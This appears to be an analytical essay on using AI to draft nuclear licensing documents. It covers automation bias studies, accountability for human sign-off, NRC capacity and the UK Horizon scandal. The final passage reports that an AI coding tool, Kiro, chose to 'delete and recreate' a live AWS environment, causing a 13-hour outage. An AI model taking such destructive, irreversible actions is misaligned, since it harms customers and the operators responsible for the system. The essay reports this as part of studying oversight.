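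Such conversions may soon be common. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that commercial applicants may now reuse analysis and test data from government demonstration reactors. On 23 November 2026 the NRC published guidance on how to do this, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Opponents of the rule said it could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that applicants must meet the same requirements as before.

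### "Experts validate"

The department summarises its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". The spokesperson said the department intends to have AI write drafts and experts refine and review them. If that works, experts will spend less time typing and more time on judgement. It depends on whether people who check a fluent draft find its errors and come to understand the plant. There is some reason to doubt that they will, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself.

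The developers also reply that the tool exposes gaps. According to the department, Gordian "comprehensively identified" missing or incomplete information. Confirming this would require a separate list of the gaps. Suppose the analysis lacked 40 things that the NRC requires and Gordian listed 30 of them. An expert might be impressed by the list, and she couldn't tell that it omitted ten gaps unless she had made her own.

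Still, the claim is plausible, because a tool that isn't allowed to write anything without a citation has to leave gaps visible, while a hurried author can cover them with a vague sentence. The spokesperson attributed the chapter's incompleteness to its preliminary sources, not to the tool. That also seems reasonable, but it means the trial couldn't show how Gordian performs with a finished analysis. The department plans a pilot with approved safety documents from willing participants. The pilot would require a more secure computing environment than the trial, which used only open documents.

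### Figures that have dated

Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is now largely out of date. They cite a 2024 OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% on short factual questions. Both models have had several successors, and the test measured what they could recall without looking anything up, which is not how Gordian works. The 2026 citation tests by Onweller and colleagues are closer to Gordian's task. The best model in the earlier table had 77% of its claims supported, which would still be poor for a licence application, although that figure came from web searches.

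Guerra and Khlaaf also compare the scores below 50% with the "95–99 percent safety reliability rates expected for nuclear systems". This comparison isn't valid, because a safety system's reliability is the chance that it operates when needed, and a factual quiz doesn't measure that.

Guerra and Khlaaf infer that careful review could make AI-assisted licensing slower than writing by hand. They cite a study by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. Their inference is possible, but the study offers little support for it because it tested early-2025 tools in a different profession. Current figures for licensing come from people who favour the technology. The department cites a study by its own reactor innovation centre, which estimates that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review by as much as 50%. *Artificial intelligence is cutting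 months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a claim by Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, that AI is already shortening her agency's reviews.

### What would count as evidence

Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), examined how researchers test language models on a related task, writing a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, identifies 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of whether the method was effective.

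In four works, researchers quizzed the model about the notation engineers use for safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals online, and a model can repeat a manual without being able to build a sound argument. In six, researchers checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one of these, they gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and asked it for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. The model's answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had listed. But the examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model may have remembered them. They were also small, academic and far simpler than a real safety case.

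Graydon and Lehman conclude that no study had demonstrated the method's effectiveness. Their conclusion rests on the evidence available in early 2025 and doesn't show that the method fails, let alone that it would fail with current models. By their criteria, the Gordian trial improves on the studies they criticise because 208 pages drawn from expert safety analyses is not a toy example, but it is weaker in that the department describes no human-written chapter for comparison.

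They also suggest that if a model is useful because it has absorbed common weaknesses in safety arguments, a checklist of those weaknesses might help engineers just as much, and the engineers would still do the thinking. The right comparison is between the complete systems, including the people. Graydon and Lehman argue that supervising a model is a different task from writing the argument, and that we don't know how well people do it. Guerra and Khlaaf quote the NASA review's warning that the change of role "might set the human up to fail". Better models don't settle this question, because it is about the person supervising them.

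Bloomfield writes that engineers should for now have to justify using AI in safety arguments, but that in future they may have to justify not using it. The Gordian trial doesn't yet provide the evidence needed for that change.

### In plants that already run

Operating plants use AI for less formal work. In August 2026 the California firm Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for nuclear staff, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted by Slashdot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one function that answers plain-language questions from NRC guidance and industry reports, and another that searches records of operating experience. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the search matches records by meaning and context as well as keywords. Such a search might have found the pump memorandum that the drafting tool missed.

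Other tools come closer to advising operators. Nuclearn (2026) announced one that combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and design documents to help engineers diagnose alarms. The company says several plants already use it and respond to alarms much faster, but gives no figures. It also says it designed the product with the industry's audit-trail requirements in mind.

Plants also use people, and increasingly software, to sort reports of defects. Staff file a *condition report* for anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* reports that experienced employees spend tens of hours reviewing these reports, judging how serious each problem is and what to do about it. The work costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and people make mistakes because it is manual and subjective. Idaho National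 Laboratory developed MIRACLE to automate the handling of these reports.

For accountability, the important error is filing a serious report as trivial. Appendix B requires a plant to find the cause of a significant problem, but a misfiled report never triggers that requirement. Suppose a plant gets 10,000 reports a year, 200 of them significant, and the software files two of the 200 as trivial. If staff reread a random 5% of the reports filed as trivial, they have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. People sorting by hand could easily miss more than two, but they would have read all 10,000 reports, and someone might remember that three minor leaks had occurred near the same valve.

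Plants need evidence on how often such tools are wrong. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports that in September 2025 Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory announced plans for an open benchmark of language models on nuclear tasks. Atomic Canyon allowed six months to select the data and define the tasks and scores, and also promised to release the evaluation software. A vendor that helps write the test for its own market has a conflict of interest, though open data would let others check the test.

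### Can the NRC keep up?

If applicants can draft a chapter in a day, the NRC needs enough people who can tell whether it is right. The agency's workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 employees in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Those figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, as cited in a Freedom Bunker opinion article that argues recent staff losses did little harm. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He said that the most senior and experienced staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them.

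More cuts may follow. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request is about 8% below the previous year's budget, and the White House proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time employees.

The case for the NRC is stronger than these numbers suggest. Most of the industry representatives and officials the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or slow reviews, and by spring 2026 new hires outnumbered departures. The agency also approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, against an earlier estimate of 36. But the speed of an approval doesn't show how thorough the review was, and the GAO considered it too soon to say whether new procedures had made up for the lost staff. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the NRC had implemented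 none of the nine priority recommendations it received in May 2025. The GAO lists advanced reactor licensing among the areas that need prompt attention.

AI drafting could add to the pressure. If it led applicants to submit three times as many pages while the NRC had 16% fewer people, there would be about 3.6 times as many pages per employee. Reviewers could use AI too, and the agency has begun to. Its inventory of AI uses has only four entries. FedScoop reports that they include Microsoft 365 Copilot and SimplifAI, a tool the agency built itself. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said the agency was exploring AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections, and teaching staff how to challenge the results.

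A reviewer's AI is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the applicant's. Gordian runs on Microsoft's cloud and the NRC uses Microsoft's assistant. They don't necessarily share a model, but the NRC couldn't rule that out without knowing which models an applicant had used.

Carusone said that the NRC needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. These are good questions for Gordian. In September 2026, the agency was still months away from publishing its new AI strategy, so applicants were adopting AI tools before they knew what the NRC would ask. The NRC has also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA, which may leave fewer outside experts to ask these questions on its behalf.

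### Gordian on the five components

The published evidence can't show whether the workflow meets the parity standard, because there is no manually written chapter for comparison. It does suggest where the workflow might improve on manual practice and where it might fall short.

The record is promising because a chapter that cites a source for each claim is easier to check than one with only a list of references at the end, which is probably all that some manual chapters have. However, the department and Everstar don't say whether they kept the retrieved passages, the model version and the expert's edits. According to the Substack essay, an NRC reviewer will eventually ask which model version wrote a section and whether anyone has changed the tool's configuration since, and there is currently no formal basis for an answer.

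The skill modules may record reasons better than manual practice does. An engineer who converts a safety analysis by hand may never write down why she matched a passage to a particular NRC requirement. In Gordian's case, experts had to write the matching rules in advance, and an inspector could read and criticise them. But the rules explain the general method. The figures the tool confused needed individual judgements, and for those a citation shows only where the number came from.

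The trial hardly tested the idea of naming a responsible person, because neither release identifies the expert and no applicant had to take responsibility for the chapter. In a real application, 10 CFR 50.9 would make the company answerable to the NRC, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone there understood the chapter as well as a human author would have.

Outside scrutiny is the weakest component. The organisations promoting the tool also reported its results, and the releases mention no assessment by anyone clearly independent. FedScoop lists the NRC as a collaborator, though the department's announcement doesn't. If the NRC took part, its staff may have learned something useful about the tool, but it would be better for reviewers who didn't help with the trial to judge the first real application.

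Correction could improve the most. The spokesperson disclosed a specific fault, which is more than many vendors do, and experts can revise a skill module once and rerun the whole chapter. But the tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies was still only planned, and a rerun might change passages that were right the first time, so someone would have to compare all 208 pages with the old version.

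## Does a human signature keep someone answerable?

The Department of Energy relies on experts to validate Gordian's drafts, and validation ends with somebody's signature. Whether the signer can give a forum a useful account depends on what they did before signing. Psychologists have studied for decades what people do when a machine has already given them an answer.

### Silence and bad advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, someone follows wrong automated advice even though available information contradicts it. An engineer who approves 12 bar because that figure is in the draft makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if she never looks for the memorandum on warm cooling water because the draft contains no reference to it.

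The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a series of experiments for NASA, described in her final report, *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to a hundred events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

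Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet they guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses at the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer at the 12 where it failed. If a mistake at one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake at one of the other 88, the aid would have increased the total harm.

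Skitka also wanted to know whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In one of her scenario studies, 61 students imagined supervising a shift at a nuclear plant. The computer and the gauges gave conflicting readings on whether the reactor was overheating, and Skitka told the students how reliable each was. Given both sources, they showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly hadn't checked the gauges. A choice on paper is much easier than a real shift, but the result is encouraging for drafting tools, because software can easily display the source passage beside the figure, though it would have to show enough of the page to include the words "safety limit".

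### What makes people check

A second person made no significant difference in Skitka's next experiment, which is worrying because the manual process relies on a second engineer. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omissions.

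The pairs watched one screen together, and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. The result therefore applies better to a colleague who reads the same draft between other jobs than to one who repeats the calculation by a different method.

Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students answerable for different aspects of a similar flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Answering for other aspects of the task did not give the same protection. A manager who asks only whether a chapter will be ready on time makes its reviewer accountable for the wrong thing.

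The result is less clear for professionals. In a 1998 study of airline pilots in a simulator, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. When they re-examined the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. It is harder for an organisation to make people feel accountable than to require their signature.

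### When the AI gets the diagnosis wrong

Medicine has the most controlled evidence on experts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

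About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the problem. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the heatmaps. The improvement of 2.3 points over clinicians who saw no heatmap was not statistically significant, although its confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, includes the possibility of a modest benefit.

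*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a visual explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant. Language models give explanations in sentences, which may be easier to argue with than a heatmap, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how different explanation formats affect medical decisions.

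Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

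Trials with language models are more mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also reports a sign of overreliance, in its test of a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses during the consultation. It cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

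The most reassuring result comes from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians who had help from PreA, a referral chatbot, with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier told the two sets apart little better than chance, and they didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. But a reviewer's job is to catch bad assessments, and similar notes can't show whether these physicians would have done so.

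The experiment closest to document review involved schoolteachers in Greece, and PsyPost describes it as preregistered and randomised. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the researchers gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade, which they attributed either to another teacher or to an AI system. The teachers corrected over-generous grades about equally often in both cases, but they corrected harsh grades substantially less often when they thought an AI had given them. One of the researchers explained that people take strictness for competence. Engineers might make the same mistake with a draft that seems cautious, since an operating limit that is too low looks safe even if it causes needless shutdowns.

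### From the clinic to the licence application

These percentages can't be applied directly to engineering, because no plant would keep a tool that was wrong as often as the ones in these studies. Researchers deliberately introduced errors into 12 of the 40 suggestions in the mammogram study and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The strength of the bias also varies, and some experiments with civil servants have found no general tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice to a human expert's.

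However, a better tool can make its users less careful. If 1% of a tool's entries are wrong, an engineer who carefully checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). She could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) calls this learned carelessness and suggests that a review aid may cause its worst failures after people have got used to it being right. Adam Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a Washington research organisation that supports nuclear power.

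Nuclear reviewers also have more time than clinicians, who may decide in minutes. A licensing review takes months and passes through several layers of staff who must justify their conclusions in writing. Stein counts these as advantages but thinks slow work has its own dangers. Over months or years, reviewers may come to treat the absence of a warning from the tool as evidence that nothing is wrong. They may lose skills they no longer use, and each may assume that a colleague has done the checking. They also get less feedback than a clinician, who may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong because the patient doesn't improve.

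The most important difference is probably how hard the answer is to check. A radiologist can't look up the correct rating of a mammogram, but the engineer can open the tank calculation and read the figure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify. So engineers will probably do better than the radiologists on a figure that appears on a single page, provided they open the page. They might do no better on a claim that a safety margin is adequate, which could take a week to test. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited, so the medical results give good reason to expect the problem but don't reliably indicate how large it is.

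### Letting the machine do it

An engineer who checks badly may still be honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) examined whether handing a task to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

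About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote explicit rules for the machine, and to about 50% among those who chose the examples it learned from. Fewer than 20% were honest when they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. The pattern was almost the same in a second study.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could more plausibly deny intending to. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly lied, while someone who moves a setting towards profit hasn't told the machine to lie about anything in particular. The results suggest that people feel less responsible for what they leave vague, although the figures measure behaviour rather than feelings.

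Similar choices arise at a plant. Gordian's skill modules are fairly close to explicit rules. A manager who instead tells a tool to write a chapter that the NRC will accept has set a goal, and if the draft glosses over a missing test, nobody asked for that. Engineers have professional reputations and legal duties that the participants didn't have, so they would presumably cheat far less. But the engineer who signs the chapter may not know about the manager's instruction, and someone should have to answer for that instruction too.

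### The nearest human

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for what machines do, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the wrong person will be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology, and by extension the organisations behind it, by letting blame fall on the nearest human, who may have had very little control.

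One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. Their mistake was serious, but it resulted partly from a misleading light that somebody else had designed.

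Elish is describing a tendency, and operators can be careless, but the pattern could easily recur with AI drafting. Suppose a company gives an engineer two working days to review a 208-page chapter, which is less than five minutes a page. She signs the chapter with the 12-bar entry still in it. The vendor can say that its terms require human review, and the company can point to her signature. Lay people also tend to put most of the blame on the person who took over from the machine, even when that person was badly placed to prevent the harm.

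This is unfair to her, and it can also make the process less accountable than if the form had no signature. On Nissenbaum's view, she can owe an explanation without being to blame, and hers would be worth hearing because she knows how little time she had. But if the forum stops once it has found a culprit, it may never ask who set the two-day limit. With no name on the form, an investigator would have had to look at how the company organised the work.

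### A person to do what?

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combination of the two can have the weaknesses of both, or new ones that neither had alone, though the lists make it tempting to expect the strengths of both. The physicians who got little benefit from GPT-4 fit this argument quite well.

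The person who signs might be there to catch errors, explain the decision to those affected, slow the process down, or take responsibility when something goes wrong. The engineer at the plant needs time and the source documents to catch errors, and she needs to understand the tank to explain the operating limit. But she can take the blame just by signing, which is also enough to satisfy a rule whose only requirement is that "a qualified person must approve the document."

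Stein describes a case in which human oversight existed in name only. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis found that the operators' training had not put enough emphasis on independently verifying the system's classifications.

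Crootof, Kaminski and Price want regulators to govern the whole system of people and machines, and to decide what the person is for. They don't conclude that the person should be removed. The drawback is that their approach is harder to enforce than simply requiring a signature. An inspector can see in seconds whether a form has a signature but needs much longer to find out whether the signatory had time to think, which is partly why the simpler rule survives.

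### Deciding before looking

Stein's paper tries to give the reviewer a real job by having a qualified person form an initial judgement on safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's output. For the tank entry, the reviewer would get the calculation and the question but not the draft. She writes down 9 bar, with a note that 12 is the safety limit. When she then opens the draft, its figure of 12 contradicts her own answer. She could check for omissions in a similar way, by listing what a section ought to cover before she reads it, though she would still miss a memorandum that neither she nor the tool knew about.

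A reviewer who judges first may still abandon her answer after reading the draft. Stein cites medical studies in which clinicians changed correct answers to wrong ones, at rates of 6% to 11%, after consulting an automated aid. But because the reviewer's first answer is in writing, an inspector can see if she later changes 9 to 12 and ask her why.

It is also time-consuming, because it repeats some of the work that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a chapter has 300 figures and each takes half an hour to work out from the sources. Checking them all would take 150 hours, but checking only the 40 that matter most to safety would take 20. Stein restricts the requirement to cases where an undetected error would justify the extra work. Someone then has to choose the 40 figures, and preferably the AI tool should not make that choice.

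Secondly, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the AI's finding. A formal right isn't enough if her manager treats every rejection as a delay, so Stein wants reviewers to write down their doubts and organisations to protect those who disagree. Thirdly, staff should do selected reviews without AI, on a schedule, to keep the skills they need to judge its work. Andreas Bye, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, raises the same concern in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), asking whether a generation that has only reviewed, and never written anything, will still be able to review.

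Bye also suggests mixing good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert, which he calls a "wild idea". It might work in training, but in real licensing work someone would have to remove every planted error before the document was sent out.

None of the nuclear proposals includes a test of whether it works. The table also lists two cheaper measures from Skitka's work, which have some evidence to support them.

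| Measure | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Repeats part of the work, so it suits only the most important findings | Stein reports no test in nuclear review. In medicine, some clinicians still abandoned correct first answers. |
| Authority to reject | Delays, and disputes that someone senior has to settle | Stein reports no test. |
| Practice without AI | Staff time, and keeping manual tools and procedures usable | Stein reports that aviation training with deliberate failures reduces the bias without removing it. No test in document review. |
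| Source shown beside the draft | Some software design | Skitka's students showed no bias when they saw both sources, but only in imagined scenarios. |
| Training about the two errors | A short course | Skitka's students made a third fewer commission errors and no fewer omissions. |

Stein also relies rather heavily on the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which he cites as showing that accountability works when people internalise it and that procedural compliance protects them less. But the researchers imposed accountability from outside, and it worked. The claim about internal accountability rests more on the pilots, where the pattern appeared only afterwards. If outside accountability for accuracy can reduce errors, a regulator can use it.

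Stein's most practical point is that the NRC could build on its existing guidance for control rooms. There, the agency already expects applicants to justify which tasks they automate and to show that operators can take over when the automation fails. Stein proposes that the NRC hold its own AI-assisted reviews to the same standard.

### What the signature should certify

"Reviewed and approved" certifies almost nothing, since it is equally true of a recalculation and a glance. No regulator has laid down what should replace it for AI drafts, but the experiments suggest some of the content. For the tank entry, an engineer might sign a statement like this:

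> I read the current tank calculation before opening the draft and took the operating limit to be 9 bar. The draft gave 12 bar, which is the safety limit. I corrected it. I did not check the other figures in this section.

With the fingerprint of the approved text attached, a forum can learn from this statement which version she saw, what she concluded for herself, and why the final figure differs from the tool's. Its last sentence may be the most valuable, because it stops others from assuming that she checked everything and protects her from blame for figures she never claimed to have examined. The statement might take a few minutes to write, on top of the work it describes.

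The reviewer can't properly certify some things. Whoever assigned the review should sign for the hours she had and her authority to reject the draft, and whoever wrote the tool's instructions should sign for the instructions. If the review then fails because she had two days for 208 pages, the manager will have signed for the decision that caused it. Some managers will dislike this, which suggests that the current form spares them some responsibility.

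More detailed statements could easily turn into boilerplate. PG&E's staff left the explanation on their clearance form blank, but a language model could now fill it in convincingly in a second, including the statement about reading the calculation first. So an inspector should sometimes put the draft aside and ask the engineer why the limit isn't 12.

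## Who can see the records, and who must answer when something fails?

An engineer who signs for an AI-assisted draft may later have to defend that signature, and she can do so only with records she can see. For years, people who ran post office branches in the UK could not see the records they needed to defend themselves. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, replaced the branches' paper accounts from 1999. It was conventional software from the technology firm Fujitsu and contained no AI. *Sub-postmasters*, who ran most of the branches under contract, had to work with whatever figures it gave them.

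### An accuser with all the records

If the cash in a branch didn't match its accounts, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. With paper accounts, she could recheck her own slips and add up the columns again. Horizon kept a detailed electronic record of transactions, but she could only print reports from the software she suspected of being wrong.

The fullest record was in an audit store that Fujitsu ran. When the Post Office wanted evidence about a branch, it sent Fujitsu an Audit Record Query (ARQ) and received an extract, known as ARQ data. Sub-postmasters couldn't send these queries. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) covers what the data contained and how Fujitsu supplied it. The public inquiry into the scandal, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), later questioned Patterson, a Fujitsu director, about how reliable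 the data was and how the two organisations had used it in criminal cases. Fujitsu's closing submissions on this part of the inquiry (Fujitsu, 2024) included a section on failings over ARQ data and another on the Post Office's failings in disclosure.

The Post Office also brought prosecutions itself, so the organisation that said money was missing could investigate the sub-postmaster, request the evidence, and decide whether to charge her and what to disclose to her lawyers.

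The law made her position worse. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), before 2000 a computer-produced document was inadmissible in England and Wales unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it wasn't. But the evidence of a fault was inside Horizon, where only her accuser and its supplier could look.

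The presumption can also mislead a court about how likely a fault is. In an invented network of 10,000 branches that balance their accounts every month, software that creates a false shortfall once in every 1,000 balances would produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by sub-postmasters cause another 60 that year, and honest mistakes cause none, the software is responsible for two-thirds of all shortfalls, even though it is right 99.9% of the time. A court therefore needs to know how often the system produces false shortfalls before it can judge an unexplained one.

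Jo Hamilton, a former sub-postmistress whose wrongful conviction a court later overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

### What has come out so far

In 2019, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects. The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that some senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

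The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report is mainly about the victims and their compensation. Williams (2026), who chairs the inquiry, explains in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes will appear together. He must first warn anyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. In mid-November 2026 the inquiry's website still offered only the first volume, so its full findings on blame are yet to come.

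The criminal investigation is slower still. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and held eight million documents. Police wanted to expand their team from 111 to 210 to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, and warned that without more staff this could take up to five years longer.

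Postmasters have received compensation sooner than explanations. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts payments at about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026. In LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, the chair of a parliamentary committee complains that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute to the compensation or when.

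Even a public inquiry with legal powers may be unable to question a witness who lives abroad. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that a former head of the Post Office's legal department, who lives in Australia, gave a written statement but no oral evidence. Williams, the inquiry's chair, said he had no adequate means of compelling her. An inspector who needed to question a foreign software vendor's staff about a model could have the same difficulty.

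### Did more records make things worse?

Horizon gave the Post Office an advantage that it hadn't had when sub-postmasters kept their own paper accounts, but records about the system also helped to clear the sub-postmasters' names. In the 2019 case, they obtained Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors, which became important evidence against Horizon. If Fujitsu hadn't kept those logs, the sub-postmasters would have found it much harder to prove that the system was at fault.

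In a press release, the Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It adds that changing the presumption wouldn't protect people when a party misleads the court. That is true, but the presumption also affects what prosecutors do before a trial. If they'd had to prove that Horizon worked, they would have had a reason in every case to ask Fujitsu about known errors.

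Horizon's records made the Post Office less accountable because the people it accused couldn't access them and still had to disprove them. The same could happen on a smaller scale at a nuclear plant. An employer might discipline an engineer because the drafting tool's log shows that she looked at the source page for only four seconds before approving the tank entry. If she can't see the rest of the log, she can't show that the tool had opened the wrong page. A plant can prevent this by giving anyone whose work appears in a log the same access as the people judging that work, and by requiring whoever relies on the log to show that it is accurate.

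The comparison is limited, since her employer doesn't prosecute her and the NRC can demand the plant's records. But she could still lose her job over a log she has never seen.

The UK government is considering whether to change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and exclude what a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. In an AI drafting log, the draft is generated and the engineer's request is captured. The list of retrieved passages could count as either, because it is a factual record of choices the software made. Probable Futures, a group of academics, proposes tiers of scrutiny for software evidence and would place the burden on the prosecution. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* also calls for urgent reform. An alternative is to keep the presumption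 and make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution. That would address the ministry's concern about dishonest parties, but it wouldn't help a defendant whose accuser had failed in good faith to look for a fault.

### Tool error or user error?

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own AI tools had played a role in interruptions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In December 2025, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate" the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

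Amazon blamed user error, saying that the access controls were misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company considered AI tools' involvement a "coincidence".

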